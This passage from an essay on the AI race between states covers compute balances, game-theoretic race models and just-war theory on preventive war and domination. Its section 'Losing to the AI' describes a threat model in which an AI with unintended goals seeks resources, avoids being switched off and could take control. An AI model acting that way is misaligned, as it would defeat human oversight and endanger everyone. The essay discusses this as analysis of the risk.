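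Even if progress is extremely fast, a state has a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its own systems. Explosive self-improvement could produce the biggest lead, but it would also leave the least time to check what the systems were doing. The scenario most likely to produce a dominant AI is therefore one in which its owner is unlikely to be able to direct it.

A decisive advantage may still be possible despite these objections, and nobody has good evidence about how likely it is. But the objections give reason to think that a state could win the race without being able to dominate the loser. If the winner had only a one-in-five chance of gaining a decisive advantage, the loser would have a four-in-five chance of escaping that kind of domination. Doubts about a decisive advantage therefore weaken the reason for fear and the reason for racing by the same proportion.

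### The balance in late 2026

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In a November 2026 report in its *Geopolitics of AI* collection, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Comparing two sites is not the same as comparing two countries, but the figures for chips also show a wide gap. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, at 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and roughly 100 times as much in 2028. China would be catching up in memory supply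 but falling further behind in chip design.

The American lead depends partly on what the United States chooses to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Washington has loosened its controls on these chips several times, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States doesn't consistently behave like a country in a race.

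The lead also extends to the discoveries that AI makes. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding their methods and say that there is no immediate threat to the public. Other governments must therefore judge their own exposure from what Washington and two American companies decide to tell them. It's a small example of the danger in premise 1, because the advantage could be used against those governments and they can't inspect it. (Fearon's advice to protect nuclear communications with strong encryption *and* printed tables of random codes looks wiser after this. Random codes that nobody reuses don't depend on a mathematical problem staying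 hard.)

On this evidence, fear of an American lead is better founded than fear of a Chinese one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assumes that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. American writers usually make the argument from the American side, as a reason for the leading country to move faster.

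It is also unclear whether China is running the same race. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution's China centre, told a US House committee that China is developing every layer of AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications, but that its policymakers don't have AGI as their goal. Rendall and colleagues find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", some of whom may benefit from it. However, Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and Ferguson describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers. Alibaba's plan isn't the Chinese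 government's, though the government could adopt it quickly. Rendall and colleagues worry that talk of a race will persuade Beijing to join one.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that advocates of racing see AI development this way. They give the outcomes rough scores, of which only the order matters, and then revise two of them.

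| What happens | Our score if the advocates are right | Our score after the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| We race alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races alone | 0 | 0 |

On the advocates' scores, racing is better than holding back whether the rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race because it would make catastrophes more likely, and the score for racing alone because winning might not bring domination.

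They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, but the improvement is small, because racing now ties with holding back if the rival holds back and is still better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case against racing therefore also depends on their argument that a state's choice affects its rival's. Racing convinces the rival that it must race too, while a state that holds back can use deterrence or agreements to discourage the rival from racing. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens.

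They also mention, but leave out of the scores, that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, a mutual race could score lower than letting the rival race alone, and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

### When fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds a model around that possibility. (Dung co-wrote both this paper and the one by Rendall and colleagues, so the two aren't independent.) In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that the AI escapes control, a figure based on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses avoids this risk. Four quantities determine which choice is in a state's interest.

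- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. The larger it is, the more likely the leader is to win if both states make the same choice.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is the harm to *both* states if the AI escapes. Its payoff is −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1.
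- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far a lead or a burst of speed improves the chance of winning. When σ is small, even a slight lead is nearly decisive.

When *W* = 1, subjection is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse catastrophe is than subjection, in units of the difference between subjection and victory. If *C* = 1, catastrophe is as far below subjection as subjection is below victory.

Suppose two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins about 82% of the time. The payoffs to either state, worked out from the model's formula, depend on the cost of catastrophe:

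| What happens | *C* = 1 | *C* = 3 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| We race, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| We pause, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 0.28 each, when they could have had 0.50 each by both pausing. They race even though both think catastrophe is much worse than subjection, because pausing alone seems to make subjection so much more likely. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption.

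At *C* = 3, a state does better to match its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if it races. This is the world of Trust, which resembles Rousseau's stag hunt. A state should pause if it thinks the rival is more than about 48% likely to pause, a threshold like the one in Kydd's game. At *C* = 10, a state does better to pause whatever the rival does, and the result is Safe Harmony.

The boundaries come from two conditions. Let *s* be the chance that a racer who wins keeps control (0.85), let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

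*C* > [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

and it prefers to pause even beside a racing rival when

*C* > [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

For the equal states above, the boundaries are about 1.6 and 8.9. Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe below 1.6, and the reverse is true above 8.9. In between, the choice depends on what each state expects the other to do.

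The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* = 2. The leader should pause, since it is likely to win anyway and racing only adds danger. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing against a pausing leader, and at this value of *C* that is worth the added risk of catastrophe. Even then, the leader does better to keep pausing. In this example, the laggard will pause too only if it thinks catastrophe is at least about 3.6 units worse than subjection. If the United States is well ahead, Subversion may describe its situation better than the prisoner's dilemma does, though nobody can say how a lead in chips translates into Δ.

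A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With *W* = 0.7, the boundaries for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. So if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, that would also help to prevent a race. More uncertainty has a similar effect, because sprinting improves a state's chances less when luck matters more. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it.

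Even when both states pause, the model ends with one of them winning safely and, if *W* = 1, the other subjected. The 0.50 is therefore the value of an even chance of ruling or being ruled. This matters to the argument for domination because the model leaves out the outcome that a security-seeking state most wants, in which neither dominates the other. Suppose a mutual pause could lead to that outcome and such a state valued it at 0.9. Pausing would then be better than racing against a pausing rival, which would bring only about 0.70 even at *C* = 0, when catastrophe is no worse than subjection. The state would still want to race against a racing rival if *C* were low. The case for racing therefore depends almost entirely on expecting the rival to race, and a state that wants only safety has no reason to race first.

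Governments act on the cost of catastrophe as they perceive it. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters, to polls in which most Americans say AI poses risks to humanity, and to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These are evidence of concern among researchers and the public, but weaker evidence of concern among decision-makers. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump declaring in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which comes close to assuming that *W* = 1 and *C* is small.

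### Losing to the AI

Rendall and colleagues give three reasons to fear an AI race. First, a state may lose, since at most one can win. Second, the race may cause a war. Rivals would hurry AI into their armed forces and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and a weakening state might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. AI power is also harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides could expect to win the same war. Third, people could lose control of the AI, which might then become the dominant power.

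The last of these is new in the history of arms races, although the reasoning behind it is familiar. An AI may acquire goals that its makers didn't intend, because training rewards behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. Whatever its goals, having more resources and not being switched off would probably help it achieve them. Rendall and colleagues note that this resembles realist theories about states. In Mearsheimer's theory, great powers seek power because it protects whatever else they want, and a capable AI might do the same without hating anyone. Rendall and colleagues also foresee a security dilemma in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects people to shut it down, and both have a reason to act first.

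Researchers still disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Power-seeking AI might not be strong enough to take over, so this figure isn't an estimate of the chance of takeover.

Aschenbrenner argues that the same danger is a reason to race, because a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its systems safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would let the United States get so far ahead without going to war and that Washington would use the time for safety, in which it has shown little interest. Another difficulty is that, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard may race hardest just when the leader slows down.

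A government that races to superintelligence may reduce the chance that a foreign state will rule it while raising the chance that an AI will. In the model, the chance of AI rule is 15% when both states race, whichever comes first. Premise 1 names only "other states" as possible masters, but a government that wants above all never to be dominated has to consider both risks.

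## Does a threat that may come later justify acting now?

A government that fears a rival can act early by racing or by attacking while the rival is still weak. People who defend premise 4, that we may do what our safety requires, usually appeal to self-defence, since almost everyone agrees that a person may hurt or even kill an attacker to stay alive. But one condition of that permission is that the attack must be under way or about to happen, and the danger in premise 1 may be decades away.

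### The conditions of self-defence

Law and ordinary morality usually set four conditions.

- **An unjust threat.** The attacker must have no right to do the harm. A burglar can't plead self-defence against the police officer who comes to arrest him. Everybody starts with a right not to suffer harm, so we need some reason why this person can't complain.
- **Imminence.** The attack must be under way or about to start. Until then the attacker may have a change of heart, the victim may find help, and the victim may simply be wrong about what is coming.
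- **Necessity.** No less harmful defence would work. Even an attacker has a claim not to suffer pointless injury.
- **Proportionality.** The defence must not do far more harm than it prevents. Nobody may kill to avoid a slap, even if killing is the only way to avoid it.

Philosophers disagree about why attackers lose their protection from harm. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, whose *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625) helped to shape the law of war, based self-defence on every creature's urge to preserve itself. In the chapter *Defense of Person and Property*, he concludes that we may resist even a blameless attacker, such as a sleepwalker or a soldier who mistakes us for somebody else. Many recent writers think instead that attackers lose their protection because they are responsible for the threat. On either view, it is hard to see why people who aren't attacking anyone, and haven't decided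 to, should lose theirs.

Grotius required a threat to be imminent even when the threat was murder. He held that someone who discovers a plot to poison them may not kill the plotter, because they have time to go to the law. Imminence matters here mostly as a sign that force is necessary, since the victim of a distant threat nearly always has another remedy. States have no court to go to, and Grotius let governments act against more remote dangers than private people may. But Panizza (2005) points out in *Political Theory and Jurisprudence in Gentili's De Iure Belli* that Grotius treated this as punishment for a wrong the other side had already begun.

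### Pre-emption and prevention

Pre-emptive action is force used against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action is force used against a threat that may arise later. Lawyers usually trace this distinction to a raid on the Niagara River in December 1837. Rebels against British rule in Canada held an island in the river, and an American steamer, the *Caroline*, carried supplies to them. A British party crossed to the American side at night, set the ship on fire and sent it drifting towards the falls. At least one American died. In 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted this test the next year but argued that the raid met it.

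Taken literally, Webster's test would rule out nearly every military operation, because even the raid on the *Caroline* took some deliberation. The raid was also an odd basis for a rule about anticipation, since the rebels had already been firing at the Canadian shore.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to use force against each other, and Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers conclude that a state must wait until an attack has begun. Others argue that the Charter left Webster's older rule in place, because Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent" right. Neither reading allows a state to attack because it fears a later threat. Such a state can take its case to the Security Council, which can authorise force against a threat to the peace unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it.

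Governments don't always distinguish preemption from prevention. In its 2002 national security strategy, the United States said it would act "preemptively" even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, which most writers on the subject would call prevention.

### "Just fear" from Gentili to Kant

Lawyers and philosophers had argued about prevention for more than two centuries before the *Caroline* burned, mostly over which fears are just. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria held that only a wrong already done could justify war. Alberico Gentili, an Italian Protestant who taught law at Oxford, disagreed. In his treatise on the law of war (1598), he counted a war fought from fear of attack as a kind of defence and wrote that "we ought not to wait for violence to be offered us". He also quoted Cicero's opinion that people should be free to fear what they choose.

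By itself, that would let any prince go to war whenever he was afraid. Panizza suggests that Gentili brought in the idea of power partly to limit this justification. The fear had to be of rulers who were both powerful and ambitious, and his examples were the Turks and the Spaniards, who were "planning and plotting universal dominion". He wanted other states to unite against them and maintain a balance of power, as Lorenzo de' Medici had done in Italy. So Gentili used fear to argue against anyone's hegemony. But he also wrote that "It is enough to be able to do harm", and any coalition strong enough to resist Spain would be able to do harm too. *Alberico Gentili's De iure belli* describes the treatise as an incongruous attempt to reconcile reason of state with natural law, and it does seem inconsistent here.

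Francis Bacon argued for war with Spain in a paper written for the future Charles I and published after Bacon's death (Francis Bacon, Lord Verulam, in *Certaine Miscellany Works*, 1629). He held that a preventive war fought from just fear is truly defensive, and that other states need not accept the courtesy of Polyphemus, the Cyclops who promised Odysseus that he would eat him last. But he required that the fear come from a clear view of imminent danger, not from "light Iealousies". As evidence against Spain, he noted that in 120 years it had taken Granada, Naples, Milan, Portugal and the Indies, and had tried to get England too, first by marriage to Queen Mary and then by the Armada of 1588.

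Past aggression is much better evidence of a threat than size alone. But the Armada had sailed more than thirty years earlier, so Bacon was using "imminent" rather broadly. His essay *Of Empire* also gives a looser rule, that princes must prevent any neighbour from becoming more able to harm them, whether by gaining territory or by trade. It calls "a just fear of an imminent danger, though there be no blow given" a lawful cause of war.

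Grotius rejected all this, citing Gentili by name in the margin. Attacking a neighbour because it is growing may be expedient, he wrote, but to call it just is "repugnant to every principle of equity". He held that "no full security can be enjoyed" in human life, and that against uncertain fears we should rely on providence and defensive precautions. Borrowing an example from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, he noted that a gladiator has to kill or die, but ordinary life doesn't force that choice on people. Alcibiades' warning that Athens must rule or be ruled assumes that states do face such a choice.

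Grotius allowed a person to act first when an assailant reaches for a weapon with the apparent intention of killing. The chapter *On the Unjust Causes of War* extends this to states, which must have "a moral certainty" of a neighbour's hostile intentions as well as its power. The older translation in Liberty Fund's *Hugo Grotius discusses the just causes of going to war* requires the neighbour to have "a full Intention to injure us". A neighbour's building of fortresses near the border is not a cause for war, because the worried state can build its own.

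In *Of the Just Causes of War*, a chapter of *The Law of Nations* (1758), the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel concedes that dominant powers seldom fail to oppress their neighbours when they can do it safely. But he argues that "power alone does not threaten an injury", because a state must also have the will to injure. Once a state has shown injustice or an "imperious thirst of rule", its neighbours may act on the first suspicious signs, though they should ask it for guarantees before they use force. He compares the situation to meeting a stranger in a forest who levels a musket at you. You may defend yourself before you are certain that the stranger will fire.

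Vattel argues that the right to act against a danger grows with both the probability and the size of the harm. He also says that states can respond without going to war. They can form a confederacy against the strong power, grant each other trading privileges that they refuse to it, and join any victim of its first injustice. He thinks that states that stay alert in this way have nothing to fear, since a power hardly ever becomes great without giving someone just cause for complaint.

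Vattel's main example weakens the case for preventive war. When the king of Spain left his throne to a grandson of Louis XIV of France, much of Europe fought a long war (1701–14) for fear that France and Spain would combine. The French prince kept the throne anyway. Vattel had argued that a union of the two crowns under Louis himself would have justified force. But he called the policy behind the actual war "too suspicious", even though the governments that fought it had decades of evidence about Louis's ambitions.

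Immanuel Kant seems to have taken both sides. In a 1795 essay on peace, he asks whether a state may attack a neighbour that has become formidable, on the assumption that the neighbour will oppress others because it can. He says no, because a policy is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. A state that announced this policy would bring on the harm it feared sooner, because the stronger neighbour would strike first. Two years later, in *The Science of Right*, he wrote that in the state of nature a neighbour's armaments give a state a "right of prevention", and that a threat can come "merely by the formidable increase of the power of another state".

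One possible reconciliation is that Kant's right of prevention applies only where there is no law, a condition he thought states had a duty to leave by forming a federation. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* reads him in roughly this way, and the political theorist Susan Shell argues that he was less averse to force, including pre-emptive war, than his reputation suggests. This reading helps Gentili's side a little, since states are still in that condition. But the argument from publicity is more useful here, because a frightened state has to consider what its rivals will do once they know that growing strong is enough to get them attacked.

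### How much threat is enough?

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer describes a scale of anticipation that runs from Webster's split-second reflex to preventive war, which responds to a distant danger. He thinks Webster's rule is too strict for states. In his view, a state may strike first if its enemy has shown a clear intent to injure it, the enemy's active preparations make that intent dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk.

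Walzer applies his test for striking first to the Six-Day War. In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled the United Nations force and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel attacked on 5 June. Walzer accepts that Egypt probably didn't mean to start the war itself, but he thinks Israel had what earlier writers called "just fear", because Egypt had deliberately put it in danger. His test is looser than the old rule, since an intention to endanger is easier to prove than an intention to invade, but it still doesn't justify attacking a rival only because it has grown stronger.

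Walzer follows Edmund Burke in arguing against preventive war. He argues that states which fought over every shift in the balance of power would fight countless wars and gain nothing by them. David Luban, a philosopher of law, argues similarly in *Preventive War* (2004) that a general permission for preventive war would apply to both sides of every rivalry. If two hostile neighbours may each attack the other for what it might do later, each has good reason to expect an attack, and so a better reason to attack.

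Luban makes an exception for rogue states, meaning states whose militarism, ideology, record of violence and growing arsenal make an attack very likely. In these cases he reads imminence as probability instead of time. On his reading, an attack that is all but certain in three years justifies force as much as one that is all but certain tomorrow. This is close to Vattel's position, with a clearer list of signs. The list is sensible, but it fits weak, violent governments much better than great powers, and a state that could one day dominate the world would be a great power. Attacking one could cause the catastrophe that the attack was supposed to prevent.

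### People who have done nothing yet

The arguments so far concern states, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) considers the individual soldiers on the other side. In his view, killing people in self-defence wrongs them unless they are liable to be killed, meaning that they have lost their protection by being morally responsible for an unjust threat. In an ordinary war of defence, invading soldiers are at least taking part in the invasion. In a preventive war, the enemy's soldiers may be asleep in barracks, training for flood relief, or still at school. There may be no plan of aggression, and if there is one, they may not know about it.

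Leaders who are plotting an attack are already responsible for a threat, just as somebody who has hired an assassin is responsible for one even if the assassin won't act until next month. McMahan therefore doesn't treat acting preventively as wrong in principle. But the people most likely to be liable to attack are a few planners, and wars usually kill other people too.

A defender of prevention could reply that soldiers who volunteer for an aggressive government's army know what it may order them to do. This is somewhat persuasive about volunteers under a regime that has already attacked others, but much less so about conscripts. Also, once the preventive attack begins, the soldiers who fight back are resisting an invasion, so although they now threaten the attackers, they have a good claim to be the ones acting in self-defence.

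In *The Problem with Prevention* (2007), David Rodin argues that neither self-defence nor an appeal to good consequences can justify preventive war. The self-defence argument fails because the targets are not yet engaged in any wrongful attack, and the appeal to consequences fails because nobody can predict a war's long-run effects well enough to show that it would do more good than harm. Rodin's second point is harder to accept in full, because the same uncertainty means we can't know that a preventive war would do more harm than good either. But the burden of proof is on the government that wants to start the killing, so the uncertainty still counts against going to war.

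Somebody who accepts all this can still defend preventive war as a lesser evil, arguing that the attack wrongs innocent people but is permissible because it prevents something far worse. This seems to me the only promising way to defend premise 4, though its conditions are hard to meet.

 

### When waiting means losing

Suppose a rival will probably have a decisive strategic advantage in two years. Force could stop it today, but nothing could stop it then. If its victims waited until an attack was imminent in the ordinary sense, they would already have lost. Vattel raised this problem when he asked whether we must "delay to avert our ruin till it is become inevitable."

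In a hypothetical case from the legal scholar Paul Robinson, a kidnapper tells his prisoner that he will kill him in a week, and brings him food every morning. The prisoner could kill the kidnapper on any of those mornings and escape. If we insist on imminence, he has to wait until the kidnapper comes in with the knife. That can't be right, because the usual reasons for waiting are that help may arrive or the evidence may improve, and neither applies here. Necessity can therefore replace imminence as the test for using force, at least in principle.

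But the kidnapper has announced the plan and has already committed a serious crime against the prisoner. A state that is only growing stronger has done neither. For its case to be similar, a government that wanted to attack would need good evidence for four claims:

1. The rival will get the advantage.
2. It will use the advantage to subject others.
3. Nothing less harmful, now or later, would prevent this.
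4. Force would prevent it, and not merely delay it or make the rival more dangerous.

If each claim is 80% likely given that the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%, so the war would probably be needless or futile. Even at 95% each, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one is false. The third claim is especially hard to establish, because alliances, a secure nuclear deterrent, better defences and an agreement with the rival would all have to fail. People who urged preventive war against the Soviet Union after 1945 also thought that time was running out, but the domination they feared never came.

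Even if subjection would be permanent, a judgment of proportionality has to include the harm a war would do to harmless states. Vattel's ratio might seem to justify war over a small chance of permanent subjection, because the stakes make up for weak evidence. But if a government attacks whenever it sees a 5% chance that a rival will try to subject it, and its estimates are accurate, it will attack an average of nineteen harmless states for every dangerous one. In Kydd's reassurance game, a doubt of that size could make it sensible to stay armed, but staying armed does a harmless rival far less damage than invading it.

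Another reply is that a rival with a decisive advantage already dominates us, whatever it intends, so the second claim isn't needed. This is a serious objection to Vattel, who thought that power without the will to injure was no threat. It gives us a reason to resist the rival's advantage, but it doesn't make that advantage worth a war, since living under a power that is never used is a lesser harm than conquest, and many small states live beside neighbours they couldn't stop. The reply also counts equally against an attacker who hopes to gain the same unchecked power.

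### Who judges the evidence?

A frightened government is a poor judge of future threats, and its mistakes harm other people. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane start from this problem in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They think a complete ban on preventive force is too strict, because some threats to basic human rights may be too grave to leave until later, but that letting each state decide for itself is far too permissive.

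Under their proposal, a government that wanted to use preventive force would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree in advance to an impartial inquiry afterwards. If the inquiry found the case had been bad, the government would face penalties. States that had blocked a justified action would have to answer for that too. If the Council failed to act, the government could turn to a coalition of democracies and would be held accountable in the same way. If these rules had bound the United States in 2003, it would have had to answer for its mistake about Iraq's weapons.

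The scheme would probably make governments more careful about weak evidence. It would work least well for a threat that will soon be unstoppable. If the preventive attack succeeds, investigators can find out what the rival had built but not what it would have done. If the attacker comes out of the war dominant, nobody can enforce a penalty against it. A great power that expects to lose its independence in two years is unlikely to wait for a vote unless the institution is strong enough to make it wait. An institution that strong could also protect that power from its rival, so premise 2 would no longer be true.

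Even force that met all of these tests could be used only to remove the threat. Webster insisted that an act justified by necessity must stay within the limits of that necessity, so a right to destroy a rival's weapons doesn't include a right to govern the rival. Vattel also held that a just cause gives no right to subjugate an enemy, but he allowed an exception for a victor who has no other way to be safe. A defeated rival can usually rebuild, so a frightened victor will usually be tempted to claim the exception.

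## Can a defensive motive justify holding power over others?

Vattel argued that a victor could subjugate an enemy if it had no other way to be safe. This goes well beyond permission to fight, because a government that rules a rival for its own safety has to keep ruling after the war ends, eventually over people who weren't born when the danger arose.

There is a serious case that a defensive motive can justify holding power over others. Somebody who would rather live under a tyrant than become one can make that choice for herself, and we might admire her for it. But a government that made the choice for millions of citizens, many of them children, would be giving up freedom it had a duty to protect. If Alcibiades was right that a state must either rule or be ruled, then power over a rival is also its only protection. And a government that takes such power out of fear seems different from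 a conqueror, who wants the rival's land or obedience for its own sake and would pursue it even if he were perfectly safe.

The appeal to motive is the weakest part of this argument. Philosophers who think intentions affect whether an act is permissible usually rely on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm intended as an end or a means from harm that is only foreseen. The doctrine may permit a pilot to bomb an arms factory knowing that some neighbours will die, but it forbids killing the same neighbours to terrify the enemy. A state that dominates a rival for safety resembles the pilot who kills to terrify, because it uses the rival's helplessness as a means to its own safety. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others reject the doctrine and think intentions don't affect permissibility at all, so on their view a defensive motive can't justify domination either. A defensive motive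 can still give some evidence of how the state will behave later, for instance whether it will stop.

### Hobbes on anticipation

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes gives frightened people more permission to dominate others than most philosophers do. He argues that people are roughly equal, because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. So everyone has similar hopes of getting what they want, and two people who want the same thing become enemies. They come to distrust each other, which Hobbes calls "diffidence." He thinks the most reasonable protection in that condition is anticipation, which means using force or trickery "to master the persons of all men he can" until nobody is left with enough power to be a danger. He considers this no more than self-preservation requires.

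Hobbes also argues that people who would be glad to stay "at ease within modest bounds" may increase their dominion over others. Some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Even if there are only a few of them, modest people can't survive for long by defence alone.

Hobbes applies this to states. He writes that kings stand like gladiators, with their weapons pointing and their eyes fixed on one another. In a later chapter, he describes kingdoms that expand their territory on any pretence of danger and do their best to subdue or weaken their neighbours, and he says they do so "justly".

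Hobbes holds that where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law nothing is unjust. What he calls the right of nature is only each person's liberty to do whatever he judges best for preserving his own life. It puts nobody else under a duty to give way. Everyone has the same liberty, and it extends "even to one another's body".

Hobbes thinks this is a miserable right to have. While everyone keeps it, nobody can be secure, "how strong or wise soever he be". He concludes that reason requires people to seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it, and to use the advantages of war only when they can't. They must also give up their right to everything, provided that others do the same, and be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against them. Nobody has to disarm alone, because that would make them prey to others. Hobbes's remedy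 is a common authority strong enough to protect people from each other.

This remedy leaves room for victory. Hobbes says that a sovereign can gain power by agreement or by conquest, in which he spares his defeated enemies on condition that they obey. But the victor then becomes their sovereign and must keep them at peace and defend them, which a state that only wants a helpless neighbour isn't offering to do.

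Two other remarks by Hobbes weaken the case for anticipation between states. He says that armed kings don't produce the misery that private people suffer without a government, because their subjects can still work and trade behind the forts. If so, a king has much less reason than a lone individual to master everyone in reach. Hobbes also sets no fixed size at which a commonwealth's members can feel safe. He says it is large enough when the enemy's advantage isn't so obvious that it tempts him to attack. Waltz could have accepted that standard, and a state can meet it without ruling anybody else.

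### The rival's permission

If fear gives us permission to dominate a rival, it also gives the rival permission to dominate us, so it can't be a reason for us to rule rather than them. Hobbes makes this point in the chapter "Of the Estate and Right of Nature", where he describes a condition in which "one man invadeth with right, and another with right resisteth", and concludes that a right of everyone to everything is hardly better than no right at all.

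Frightened governments usually say that a rival's domination would be an injustice as well as a misfortune. The argument from fear also undermines that complaint. If fear justifies our ruling a rival, and the rival is afraid of us, then it would not be unjust for the rival to rule us.

A defender of premise 4 can accept all this and reply that both sides can have the same permission without contradiction. Two swimmers may race for the only lifebelt, and neither wrongs the other by trying to get there first. The reply is right that the symmetry doesn't prove domination wrong. But the swimmers' permission is narrow, since most people would say they may race but may not drown each other. The losing state also keeps its own permission, so it has no duty to submit. The winner therefore gains little safety, because the people it holds down may resist whenever they see a chance.

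The defender might argue that the two sides differ, for example because the rival has already attacked someone or because we would rule more gently. Such a difference could matter a great deal. But the justification would then rest on that difference rather than on fear, and a state with the better record could appeal to it without being afraid.

### States that threaten nobody

Hobbes advises mastering all the people one can, including those who want only to be left alone. Thucydides' account of Melos shows what this can lead to. The Melians offered to stay neutral and be friends of Athens. The Athenian envoys replied that Melian friendship would harm them more than Melian hostility, because Athens's subjects would see friendship as a sign of weakness. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Melos posed no ordinary danger to Athens, but its independence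 might have encouraged others to seek their own.

A defensive bid for domination can make us safer at the expense of people who had no part in the quarrel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if we hold back, there is a 30% chance that the rival will come to dominate everybody. If we make our own bid, we have a 60% chance of dominating everybody and the rival's chance drops to 10%. Our bid cuts our own risk of subjection from 30% to 10%, but raises every third state's risk from 30% to 70%. Someone who believes in a forced choice will say that the harmless states are going to have a master anyway, so it makes little difference to them which of the rivals it is. This would be right if the rival were certain to dominate them, but usually that isn't certain.

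She might say that her own family comes first, and governments say something similar about their citizens. Theorists disagree about how much more a government owes its citizens than it owes foreigners. In *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?*, Lovett (2016) argues that duties of economic justice are just as strong towards foreigners as towards compatriots, though he reports that most theorists in his own tradition disagree. But he observes that hardly anyone in this dispute denies that we owe something to everybody. Even Michael Walzer, whose position is about as far from Lovett's as anyone's, accepts some universal obligations.

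The dispute is also mostly about whom to help. A father may feed his own child before a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that he may take the other child's dinner. A government's special duty to its citizens can likewise explain why it spends more on its army than on foreign aid. Only a much stronger kind of partiality could justify putting harmless people under the government's power.

### After the motive has gone

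Power usually lasts longer than the motive for taking it. Mearsheimer asked Brzezinski what China would want in twenty or thirty years, and that question is just as hard to answer about the United States. If a government dominates others out of fear and asks them to trust its intentions, it is asking for trust that it refuses to give its rival.

A state that dominates others out of fear can promise to be gentle, or to give up its power once the danger has passed. But Hobbes says covenants "without the sword" are only words, and no one can force a state that dominates everyone else to keep its promises.

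Perhaps the dominant state could bind itself, with courts that hear foreigners' complaints or a treaty that limits what it may do. The effect would depend on who could enforce the limits. If only the state's own courts and voters could, its subjects would be better off than with no limits, but they would still depend on the goodwill of people who don't answer to them. If the subjects themselves could enforce the limits, the state would no longer be dominating them. So stronger limits would make the state's power easier to justify, but they would do so by reducing its domination.

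### Unchecked power as the wrong itself

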